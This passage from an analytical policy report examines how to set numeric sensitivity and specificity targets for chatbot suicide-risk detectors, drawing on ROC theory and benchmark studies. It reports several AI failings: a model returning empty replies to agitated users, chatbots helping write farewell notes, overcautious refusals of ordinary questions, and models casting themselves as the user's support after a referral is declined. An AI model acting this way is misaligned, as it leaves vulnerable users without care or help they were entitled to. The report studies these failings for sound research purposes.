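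slope = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

Suppose prevalence is 0.1% and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive. The slope at the best point is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10. Between A and B, sensitivity rises by 15 percentage points while the false positive rate rises by 0.9 points, a slope of about 16.7. Because this is steeper than 10, the operator should choose B over A, and an even lower threshold might be better.

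If a false positive does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, point A's total harm is 200 × 100 + 999 = 20,999 units and point B's is 50 × 100 + 9,990 = 14,990, so B is better. Moving from A to B adds about 60 false positives for each extra detection, so A is better when a miss is less than about 60 times as harmful as a false positive. At 1% prevalence, that threshold is about six. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the operator should use A on the general platform and B on the mental-health app, even though the detector and the harm ratio are the same.

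Choosing the ratio is the hard part, and experts can differ widely on it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold is a 10% probability, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to limits ranging from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to 1.5. Surgeons know the harms of both operations well, but legislators weighing an unneeded hotline banner against a missed crisis would know much less about the harms they were comparing.

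Still, working through the formula would force legislators to state their assumptions. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) recommends that developers of a cancer screening test agree on the prevalence, the cost ratio and the required sensitivity before deriving the required specificity from them. A legislature could follow the same steps to set a numeric target. A figure such as "95%" negotiated in committee would lack that reasoning.

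Staff capacity can also limit the choice. If clinicians could check only 2,000 flags from the million conversations, they could check all 1,799 flags at point A but not all 10,940 at point B. Ash's developers raised the threshold of their auditing model for this reason.

### Adding a second check

An operator can also improve the detector, which moves the whole curve, or add a second stage, as screening programmes routinely do. *Statistics Notes* gives the example of cancer screening, where doctors choose a cut-off that catches most cases along with many false positives, then use a further test to remove the false positives.

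This works because the initial screen raises the prevalence. Of the 10,940 conversations that point B flags on the general platform, 950 show risk, so the prevalence is 8.7% rather than 0.1%. If a slower model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity then checks only these conversations, it keeps about 902 of the true cases and 500 of the false positives, which raises the predictive value to 64%. The two stages together find more at-risk conversations than point A does, with half as many false positives.

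The calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A dark joke that fools a classifier may well fool a language model too. The calculation still shows why a legal target should apply to the whole system's result. A target that required a minimum predictive value at every stage could rule out the sensitive first stage that the combination depends on.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

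Research papers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under its ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen at-risk conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on prevalence or on a chosen threshold, so it may look attractive as a legal standard.

AUC does not determine which threshold to use, though. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* tested a model that predicts suicidal behaviour among people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed such behaviour. Its AUC was 0.77, a figure that does not change with the threshold. At the strictest published threshold, the model found one of the 52 and falsely flagged 75 other people. At a specificity of 90%, it found 19 and falsely flagged 751. At the loosest threshold, it found 47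 and falsely flagged 3,914, more than half of the people who did not later show suicidal behaviour.

An operator could even meet an AUC target with a detector that never flags a conversation. Suppose the system flags every conversation that scores above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a developer divides all the scores by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too, but no conversation scores above 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about the tumour model. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

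Two curves with different shapes can also have the same area, as *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates. This matters more when the event is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 10% means 99,900 false positives per million conversations, so most operators would want to stay near the left edge of the graph. The part of the graph where the false positive rate is below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. At a false positive rate of 1%, one detector might find 95% of at-risk conversations and another only 50%. If the weaker detector caught up at slightly higher false positive rates, their AUCs would be almost equal.

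Normolle and colleagues conclude that ROC curves may mislead people who evaluate tests for low-prevalence populations, because much of the curve covers specificities too low for mass screening. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call the AUC misleading, since it measures how well a model ranks cases and is not meant to weigh errors. But they also hold that no AUC value is high enough to label a model "useful". The two papers are compatible on this point, which is the important one for a law.

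### Limiting one error leaves the other free

A requirement of 95% sensitivity alone would accept point B, but also a much worse detector with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which would produce 199,800 false positives on the general platform. A minimum specificity alone would accept a detector that never flags anyone. A minimum predictive value alone would accept one that flagged only the ten most explicit conversations out of 1,000 and got all ten right.

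A standard engineering solution is to set a maximum false positive rate and choose the detector with the highest sensitivity within it, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. In their example, a different detector is best at each of three limits, so the limit determines which product looks best. A law could set the limit, but it would also need to set a minimum sensitivity, because otherwise operators could comply while detecting few crises.

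Requiring both, say at least 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would exclude all the bad detectors above. Point B would pass and point A would fail. Van Calster and colleagues object to such minimums. They argue that a demand for "at least 90% sensitivity", which they concede sounds reasonable, has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to meet it can vary widely with specificity and prevalence.

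A 95% sensitivity requirement would force the operator of either platform to move from A to B. That move would add about six false positives per extra detection on the mental-health app and about 60 on the general platform. The law would in effect treat a miss as at least ten times more serious on the general platform, which is hard to justify. However, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts arguably deserves the same chance of a referral on any chatbot, and a fixed sensitivity provides that as long as the detector works equally well on each.

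As an alternative, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the number of true detections minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false positive, each false positive subtracts 0.01. On the general platform, point A scores 800 − 9.99, or about 790, and point B scores 950 − 99.9, or about 850. Never flagging anyone scores zero, and flagging every conversation scores 1,000 − 9,990, or −8,990. A minimum net benefit would exclude both extremes with a single figure, but the law would have to state openly how much worse a miss is than a false positive. The minimum would also have to vary with prevalence, because a platform with fewer cases can achieve less net benefit.

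### False positives in a long conversation

So far, the detector has judged each conversation once. A detector that checks every user message can produce a false positive on each one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a harmless conversation of *n* user messages is 1 − specificity^*n*, where specificity is measured per message.

| Messages checked | 99.9% specificity per message | 99% specificity per message |
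|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

Suppose every conversation on the general platform has 50 messages. A detector with 99.9% specificity per message would raise a false alarm in about 48,700 harmless conversations, compared with 999 if its specificity were 99.9% per conversation. Even if it found all 1,000 at-risk conversations, only 2% of the flagged conversations would show risk. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per conversation, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.998% per message.

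Repetition also helps the detector find true cases. With 80% sensitivity per message, a user who expresses suicidal ideation in three messages has a 99.2% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independence. Checking more messages therefore finds more cases and raises more false alarms, just as lowering the threshold would.

The risk of a false positive accumulates over repeated mammograms. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports a risk of about 4% at the first visit and roughly 1.4% to 2.2% at each later one, adding up to 18.2% after ten visits. The risk was 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump, compared with 17.2% for those without. Chatbot users probably differ in a similar way. Someone writing a novel about grief might trigger dozens of false alarms while most users never trigger one. Fewer conversations would then be affected than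 a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests, but users like the novelist would be interrupted repeatedly.

An operator could reduce false alarms by waiting for two flags before showing a banner. With 99.9% specificity per message, this would cut the chance of a false banner in a harmless 50-message conversation from 4.9% to about 0.12% if errors were independent. It would do little for the novelist, and a user who mentioned suicidal thoughts only once would get no banner.

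## How well do current systems detect suicidal ideation?

Most tests of suicide-risk detection use invented messages. The main exception is an audit of the Ash app by Stamatis and colleagues, which used 10,000 randomly selected conversations from each of September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Slingshot AI employs four of the six researchers and partly funded a fifth.

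### Three error rates in one product

An auditing language model screened all 20,000 conversations and flagged 800. The app's live classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 as cases the classifier had missed.

Those 80 misses aren't enough to calculate the classifier's sensitivity, because clinicians never checked the 456 conversations it caught. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier found 456 of 536, or 85%. If half were, it found 228 of 308, or 74%. Its sensitivity was therefore at most 85% among the at-risk conversations that the auditing model flagged.

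The whole product did much better, because the chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation as the session ended. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it helped a user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, which the user had received a week earlier. The user later said in feedback that the urge had gone away. A law that counted missing referrals would treat all three as equal failures.

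| Part of the system | At-risk conversations caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | At most 85% of those the auditing model flagged | Not known |
| Auditing model, random sample of 600 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 594 |
| Chat model, where the classifier had failed | 77 of 80 | Not known |
| Chat model, random sample of 600 | 6 of 6 | Not known |

Whether Ash would meet a legal target of 95% sensitivity would depend on which part of the system the target applied to. On these figures, the classifier would fail, but the product as a whole would pass because it gave resources in at least 96% of the confirmed cases. The auditing model's perfect score would be irrelevant because that model does not interact with users.

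The product missed nobody in the audit's random sample of 600 conversations, so Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations showed any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of the at-risk ones.

Ash is also unusual because Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data. A general chatbot with the same kind of classifier might catch fewer of the cases the classifier misses.

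### Telling degrees of severity apart

Many operators rely on a moderation tool, a ready-made service that scores text for categories such as self-harm. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared OpenAI's tool with language models prompted with clinical definitions of each level of risk. The study came from the company Wondi AI and several universities.

A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis into four levels. Two other psychiatrists independently rated 20 of the posts, and no two raters differed by more than one level. The researchers scored each method with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

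| Level | What the post shows | Posts | OpenAI's moderation tool (F1) | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mentions suicide, no personal risk | 127 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | Passive ideation or serious distress | 54 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behavior | Active ideation with signs such as urgency | 123 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or acute crisis | 212 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.68 |

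Every method did worst on passive ideation. The best score there was 0.32, so sensitivity or predictive value was no higher than 32%.

In one configuration, the tool put 21 of the 54 passive-ideation posts in the "attempt" level. It overrated the risk in those posts rather than missing it, so these scores don't show that the tool fails to flag passive ideation. Overrating doesn't matter much if the only response is a hotline banner. It matters more in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, where severe indicators trigger further duties, and it would matter a great deal if a flag led to a call to the emergency services.

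The moderation tool looks stronger when the four levels are merged into two, scoring 0.86 at separating the lower two from the upper two. But a tool that called every post high-risk would score 0.79, because 335 of the 516 posts belong to the upper two levels. The test also contained no ordinary conversations, and Krishnan and colleagues warn against reading 0.86 as a detection result. They ran a second test on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which did not refer to suicide. The tool's score fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 it would get by calling everything high-risk.

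Using a larger model did not help. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.52 across the four levels, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.56. Haiku cost about $1 per thousand posts, so an operator could hardly argue that prompted models are too expensive. The comparison probably favours prompted models, though, because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions in the prompt.

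### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 leading models on 718 English conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side. For each conversation, a clinician decided on a list of things a good reply should do, such as acknowledging the danger or giving the 988 number. Three language models then marked each reply against the list. The researchers did the work at Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, came first overall, and a second set of judges, made up entirely of different models from the first, produced almost the same ranking.

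The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the user's distress. The best met 93.3%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. A conversation can have several recognition criteria, and replies met all of them in 68% of cases (36,337 of about 53,500, across 25 models with three runs each).

Neither figure quite measures sensitivity, because a model can respond to a crisis without naming it, and clinicians disagreed about whether such a reply counts as recognition. The test also included no ordinary conversations in which a model could raise a false alarm, so it can't measure specificity.

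When models did fully recognise a crisis, they missed at least one step involving crisis resources 35.3% of the time. This closely matches the pattern that Nix reported in TIME in October 2026. But missing a step is not the same as giving no referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies along with the conversations leading up to them:

| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
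|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| A route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A named crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

Roughly one recognised crisis in 50 (5.5% of 35.3%, or about 2%) ended with no route to human help. Once models recognise a crisis, they nearly always mention some form of human help, but about a third of the time the referral is incomplete or unsuited to the situation. The gap between recognition and referral therefore depends on whether a law requires any mention of human help or a complete and suitable referral.

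The team also tested whether the models were unable to write better replies by showing each model one of its own failed replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. Most of the lost marks were for criteria that the model could apply correctly once it saw them, even though it had picked the failed reply as the better message. This suggests that operators could fix many of the omissions with training or instructions, although the experiment doesn't explain why the models made them.

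One model in the test returned no text in 34.2% of conversations where the user became steadily more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that checked only for harmful output would have counted these empty responses as successes.

Models may do worse in longer conversations. The models averaged 74.2% of the available marks on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had only three user messages. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) described a test by the company Mpathic that used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. The six leading models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually.

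A much larger simulation had a similar result. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, generated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the users more realistic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes they also urged the user to seek support, and a metric that only counts referrals would score those replies as successes.

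Most of the chatbot laws target companion bots, but DistressBench tested general-purpose models, and there is less evidence on companion bots. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an experiment, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2025, in which researchers posed as teenagers in crises that included suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose models gave no suitable referral in about 25% of conversations. Companion bots did worse on referral and on all four other measures, including recognising when to involve a human professional.

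### What happens when the model already knows

Numeric targets for detection rest on the assumption that better detection leads to better replies. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption almost directly in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight models thousands of social-media posts about suicidal ideation or self-harm. Each model received every post in four versions: alone, with a label identifying the suicide or self-harm content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, and with both.

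The label stands in for a positive result from a detector. It made the models engage more with the user, but it did not reliably reduce faults in their replies, such as ignoring the distress or affirming a harmful belief, and sometimes it increased them. The protocol consistently reduced both faults and refusals. Many of the eight models are small, and an AI judge scored the replies, so the effects may differ in size for the leading chatbots. Still, unless the law also covered the response, an operator could meet a strict detection target with little improvement in the replies users receive.

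### False alarms on difficult messages

Verily's filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% on Verily's own test set of simulated messages, but its specificity fell to 85.9% on a different test set. These figures combine several kinds of mental-health crisis, so they don't separately measure how well the filter detects passive suicidal ideation.

Specificity can fall much further when the harmless messages resemble real crises. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding whether a conversation needs a crisis referral. In one, a language model judged the conversation directly. In the other, the same model answered 15 factual questions, a text search answered a sixteenth, and fixed rules turned the answers into a decision. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology provided the reference labels for 94 messages.

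The direct judge raised false crisis alarms 28.4% of the time (a specificity of about 72%), and the rules 48.1% of the time (about 52%). The rules did worse partly because they are designed to treat any uncertain sign of crisis as present. The clinicians chose to keep this caution after a separate test showed them that it led to unnecessary refusals.

The same experiments show how much an AI judge's verdict depends on the wording of the question. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the direct judge flagged 55 as needing to add one. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it detected one in 54. In a separate test on 500 borderline health messages, revising the rules and the wording of the questions raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%, with most of the increase coming from the new wording. An operator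 could therefore change a system's error rates considerably by editing the prompt alone.

The 99.2% specificity in the Ash sample comes from ordinary app conversations, most of which were probably easy to classify. The 52% and 72% figures come from messages that researchers chose for their relevance to mental health. The same detector could produce such different results on these two kinds of material, so a minimum specificity means little unless the law specifies which conversations it applies to.

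### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Krishnan and colleagues note is more than 1.2 million people a week. At that scale, each percentage point of sensitivity affects about 12,000 people a week, and a detector that met a 95% sensitivity target would still miss about 60,000. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own methods of finding such conversations, so it does not fully count users whom those methods overlook.

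OpenAI also reported that, on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI scored whole replies against its own standards, so the figure is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. Because the company chose hard cases, the 9% failure rate would overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use. A regulator could use the figure to compare versions of ChatGPT, but not to compare ChatGPT with a competitor that wrote its own test.

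### Language, slang and age

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. An exception is *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers Chinese group chats on the messaging app Telegram. The researchers sorted 13,312 conversation segments from 20 public groups related to suicide into six categories, from no risk to encouraging suicide, and tested more than 40 language models on them.

Without worked examples, the best model reached an average F1 of about 0.76 across the categories. GPT-5 reached 0.71, and a small open model, Llama 3 8B, reached 0.23. These scores aren't comparable with those for English Reddit posts, because the categories and the material differ. The gap between models still matters, because a small operator might well choose a cheap open model.

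Keyword filters can miss many messages that use slang or euphemism. In the Chinese chats, 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only indirect signals, such as a word for "leave" that in context meant dying. A filter that looked only for explicit words would have found at most 62.4% of the high-risk segments. The true figure could be lower, because Wang and colleagues found their segments by searching for known signals and would have missed any uncatalogued code.

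Explicit words can mislead too. One user in the dataset wrote about dying after losing a game, and experts rated the risk as low once they saw a friend's explanation. Language models handled such cases better than a keyword filter would. When the researchers masked all suicide-related words, GPT-5's score fell by only two points out of 100. Removing the surrounding conversation lowered its score by about three points and GPT-4o mini's by about five. Context also helped Ash's chat model recognise the private code that the app's classifier missed.

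Users' age made little difference to scores in DistressBench. The models averaged 70.7% on conversations with users under 18 and 71.0% on those with adults. Only two of the 25 models showed a significant gap, scoring about three points higher with adults. But clinicians and counsellors wrote the teenagers' messages, so the test may not capture how teenagers write. It also required models to offer much the same resources to both groups, although a minor may need different help.

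Equal averages could also hide differences between other groups. None of these studies compares the same detector across English dialects or among people who speak English as a second language. A single national sensitivity figure would not show that a detector worked badly for one of these groups.

### What figures the evidence supports

The evidence is reasonably good for explicit expressions of suicidal ideation and weak for passive ones. The ranges below are judgements based on studies that used different tests, and no single study measured all of them.

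| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit expressions | About 80–99% in simulated tests, and 54–100% in the random sample of real conversations | About 98–99.7% in ordinary conversations on a mental-health app, and about 86% on a less familiar test set |
| Passive or indirect expressions | Perhaps 25–80%, with no direct measurement | About 50–85% on messages that resemble a crisis |

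For explicit expressions, the upper end of the sensitivity range comes from Verily's filter and the lower end from the median model in DistressBench, where 77% of the conversations stated the distress explicitly. Some older tests are now too easy for leading models. When Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and six general-purpose models plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, all seven responded appropriately nearly every time. The random sample of real conversations is more realistic, but it contained only six true cases, so its margin of error is very wide.

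The range for passive expressions is much less certain. The upper limit is based on the assumption that passive ideation is harder to recognise than the mostly explicit distress in DistressBench. The lower limit comes from Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, which tested one open model. When a simulated user disclosed past suicidal ideation, the model named the risk in its first reply only about 27% of the time, compared with 85% for past self-injury. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to reach out to someone, even when it did not name the risk. A stronger model would probably do better, but nobody has shown by how much.

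Whether a detector passes can depend on the mix of explicit and passive cases in the test, because the two kinds of expression differ so much. Suppose a detector catches 98% of explicit expressions and 40% of passive ones. If 95% of the true cases in a test are explicit, its overall sensitivity is 95.1%. If 77% are explicit, as in DistressBench, it is 84.7%. A legislature that wanted a 95% target to mean the same thing for every operator would have to specify the mix or set a separate figure for passive ideation, and it would have almost no data on which to base that figure.

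## What does a false positive cost, and what does a miss cost?

The harm from a false positive depends on the response it triggers. If a detector flags a user's joke about dying of embarrassment and a hotline number appears, the user loses a few seconds. If police officers come to the door instead, the user may be frightened or hurt.

Whether a flag counts as an error also depends on the response it triggers. Flagging someone with passive ideation is correct if it leads to a hotline message, but a false positive if it sends the police, since only immediate danger could justify a police visit.

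### A hotline message

A single unneeded hotline message is a small burden, but it can still annoy the user. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals about refusals and redirections, and interviewed 16 of them. One user felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could.

Repetition is a bigger worry, because users may learn to ignore a banner before they need it. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) warn that people easily ignore fixed pop-up messages, especially when very distressed. They tested an interactive tool instead. For two weeks, 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts received six short surveys a day. Whenever someone rated their intent to act above 1 on a scale from 0 to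 10, the tool offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them. It ran 221 times, for 36 people. They answered it 87% of the time, so they evidently weren't ignoring it, although people in a paid study may be unusually attentive. But nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons were thinking the services wouldn't help, wanting to cope alone and finding it too much effort.

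A trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, had a better result. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko had flagged as a possible crisis. Morris co-founded Koko. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. About half also had to say how likely they were to use one, and those who said it was unlikely could read short replies to common worries. Several hours later, 39.8% of those who had seen only the list said they had used a service, compared with 48.9% of the other group.

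Only 41% of users answered the follow-up. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 16.1% and 20.5%. The trial shows that the wording around a referral can change what people do, but because every user saw the list, we can't tell how many would have sought help without it.

The two studies may differ because Koko's users saw the offer once, while the 36 adults saw theirs about six times each, often when their intent was low. There is little other evidence. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had examined whether young people use hotlines that platforms share automatically. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, still called for studies of how chatbots' responses affect clinical outcomes.

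In the Koko trial, 281 flagged users said they were not in crisis and 264 said they had written about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second said they had used a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis, so an operator that measured false positives by asking users would overcount them.

Crisis lines bear most of the burden that false positives place on anyone other than the user. If 16% of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent contacted a crisis line, that would be about 190,000 contacts a week, and at 40% it would be 480,000. These are upper-end figures, because the same people may appear week after week and stop responding when offered a crisis line. Even so, people who called without needing to would lengthen the wait for those who needed to call.

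### When the user says no

Many users decline a referral, and chatbots respond to this very differently. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The chatbot made a referral in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply. The simulated user refused each time the chatbot recommended outside help, up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5, the least persistent model, stopped recommending outside help at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through almost all ten.

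Neither extreme looks ideal. After a refusal, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time, but the models that dropped the referral soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Koko's extra messages, which increased the use of services, centered on that question. All 17 chatbots would score almost perfectly on detecting these disclosures, but detection would probably help users more on some chatbots than on others.

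### Interrupting the conversation

Some operators stop or redirect the chat when they detect risk. Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate the psychological effect of such refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to neutral. The two groups together rated the effects over the first few hours as worse than the long-term effects. The scenarios came from mostly negative news stories and Reddit posts, and many had nothing to do with suicide, so the averages are weak evidence about crises.

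The interviews give a better idea of the burden. One man was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot told him it could not give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and worried about what would happen to his information. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT redirected him, but later thought it had been right to tell him to seek help.

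An interruption can also harm people the detector flagged correctly. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. Nobody can verify those accounts, but cutting off such a conversation could be dangerous. Sentio warns that people who turn to a chatbot to avoid stigma may feel rejected if it withdraws after they disclose something painful. Operators setting a threshold for interruptions should therefore count some harm from correct flags as well as from false ones.

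### Human review and privacy

A reviewer can quickly filter out many false positives before anything happens to the user. On Koko, three trained moderators checked the posts that the classifier was unsure about, and took 77 seconds on average. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* studied another peer-support service, where moderators shared crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last assessment question. Part of that delay was deliberate, because the moderators kept talking to the user in the meantime.

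Review is harder to sustain on a large platform. Each week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If checking one conversation from each user took five minutes, the work would require 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. Checking false positives would require more reviewers.

Someone who is wrongly flagged loses privacy because a stranger reads the conversation, and the false positive can leave a record of a suicidal crisis that never happened. Detection also reduces privacy when nobody is flagged, because the software has to examine every conversation for signs of mental illness or distress. Hanson points out that an algorithm's conclusion about a user's mental state counts as protected health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which heavily restrict what companies may do with it.

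Making a detector more accurate can further reduce privacy, because developers need real conversations to train and test it. Hanson notes that identifying details make it easier to work out who wrote a text, but removing them can also remove context the model needs. If users can withdraw consent, those who confide in chatbots about their mental health may be the most likely to do so, which would leave developers with the least data on the people the detector is meant to find.

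### Telling a parent

A notice to a parent is hard to take back. The parent learns that their teenager may have written about suicide, and sometimes the teenager was writing about that parent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that, as the bill stood in July 2026, operators would by default notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm. They would also have to tell the child in advance that this could happen. The 12-hour limit leaves time for someone to read the conversation before the parent is notified.

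The number of notices would depend on what counts as substantial. *An Intervention Program for Youths* cites survey data showing that about one in five young people in the United States had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. If any such thought counted as substantial, and every young person who had one told a chatbot, about a fifth of linked families could receive a notice within a year.

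Parents would then have to decide what to do, a problem doctors already have. In *Managing suicide risk in primary care*, Albert, Gallen and Gaur (2021) responded to a proposal that psychiatrists send family doctors a standard warning about continuing suicide risk. They asked what a doctor should do after receiving similar letters about almost every patient seen by mental health services.

### A police welfare check

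An unnecessary police visit can cause fear, public embarrassment or injury, and it takes officers away from other calls. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines may trace a person's location and send police if they believe danger is imminent. They also cite media reports of harm after families asked for mental health help and police came instead, particularly in marginalised communities. Those reports show that such harm happens, but not how often.

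Fear of the police is much more common than police visits. Koko told its users that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet among users who said they were unlikely to contact a service, 42.5% said one reason was that they didn't want the police called. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who avoided 988 because it had once checked her location. The possibility of a coercive response can therefore make the hotline message less effective too.

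The prospect of intervention may also stop people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Coppersmith and colleagues explain that participants in suicide research may under-report their thoughts, or stop answering, if they know that researchers will intervene. The one direct investigation they cite found mixed support for this.

If news of police visits does deter people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, a numeric target would not reveal it. Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and the detector flags 950. After hearing about police visits, 300 of them stop mentioning these thoughts, and the detector flags 665 of the remaining 700. Its sensitivity is still 95%, because the 300 who stay silent don't count as misses, but 285 fewer people get a referral.

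### What a miss costs

The worst outcome of a miss is a death that a response would have prevented. The average harm from a miss is much smaller, because most people who think about suicide do not attempt it and a referral does not always help.

Suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts. US hospitals treat about 175 attempts a year for every 100,000 people aged 15 or over. Even if the rate among young people were ten times as high, there would be fewer than one treated attempt a year for every ten young people with serious suicidal thoughts, although some attempts never reach a hospital. Suicidal thoughts can come and go for years, and other factors usually have to coincide with them before a person makes an attempt. *Balancing the Roles of Clinicians and Police in Separating Firearms from People* describes many interacting causes, including a person's circumstances and access to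 means.

Suicidal thoughts can be dangerous. Of the 74 adults in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues, 46 had attempted suicide at some point. But the median participant had experienced suicidal thoughts on 550 days, and almost all of those days presumably passed without an attempt. Correctly detecting such thoughts on a given day therefore doesn't show whether the person will attempt suicide that day.

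*Balancing the Roles of Clinicians and Police* cites a meta-analysis of 50 years of research which found that predictions of suicidal behavior were only slightly better than chance and had not improved. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, clinicians had rated nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide as low risk, while up to 99.8% of those rated high risk did not die by suicide in the near future.

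*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies. The algorithms had sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%, and performed no better overall than traditional questionnaires. The reviewers judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering them all effective aftercare.

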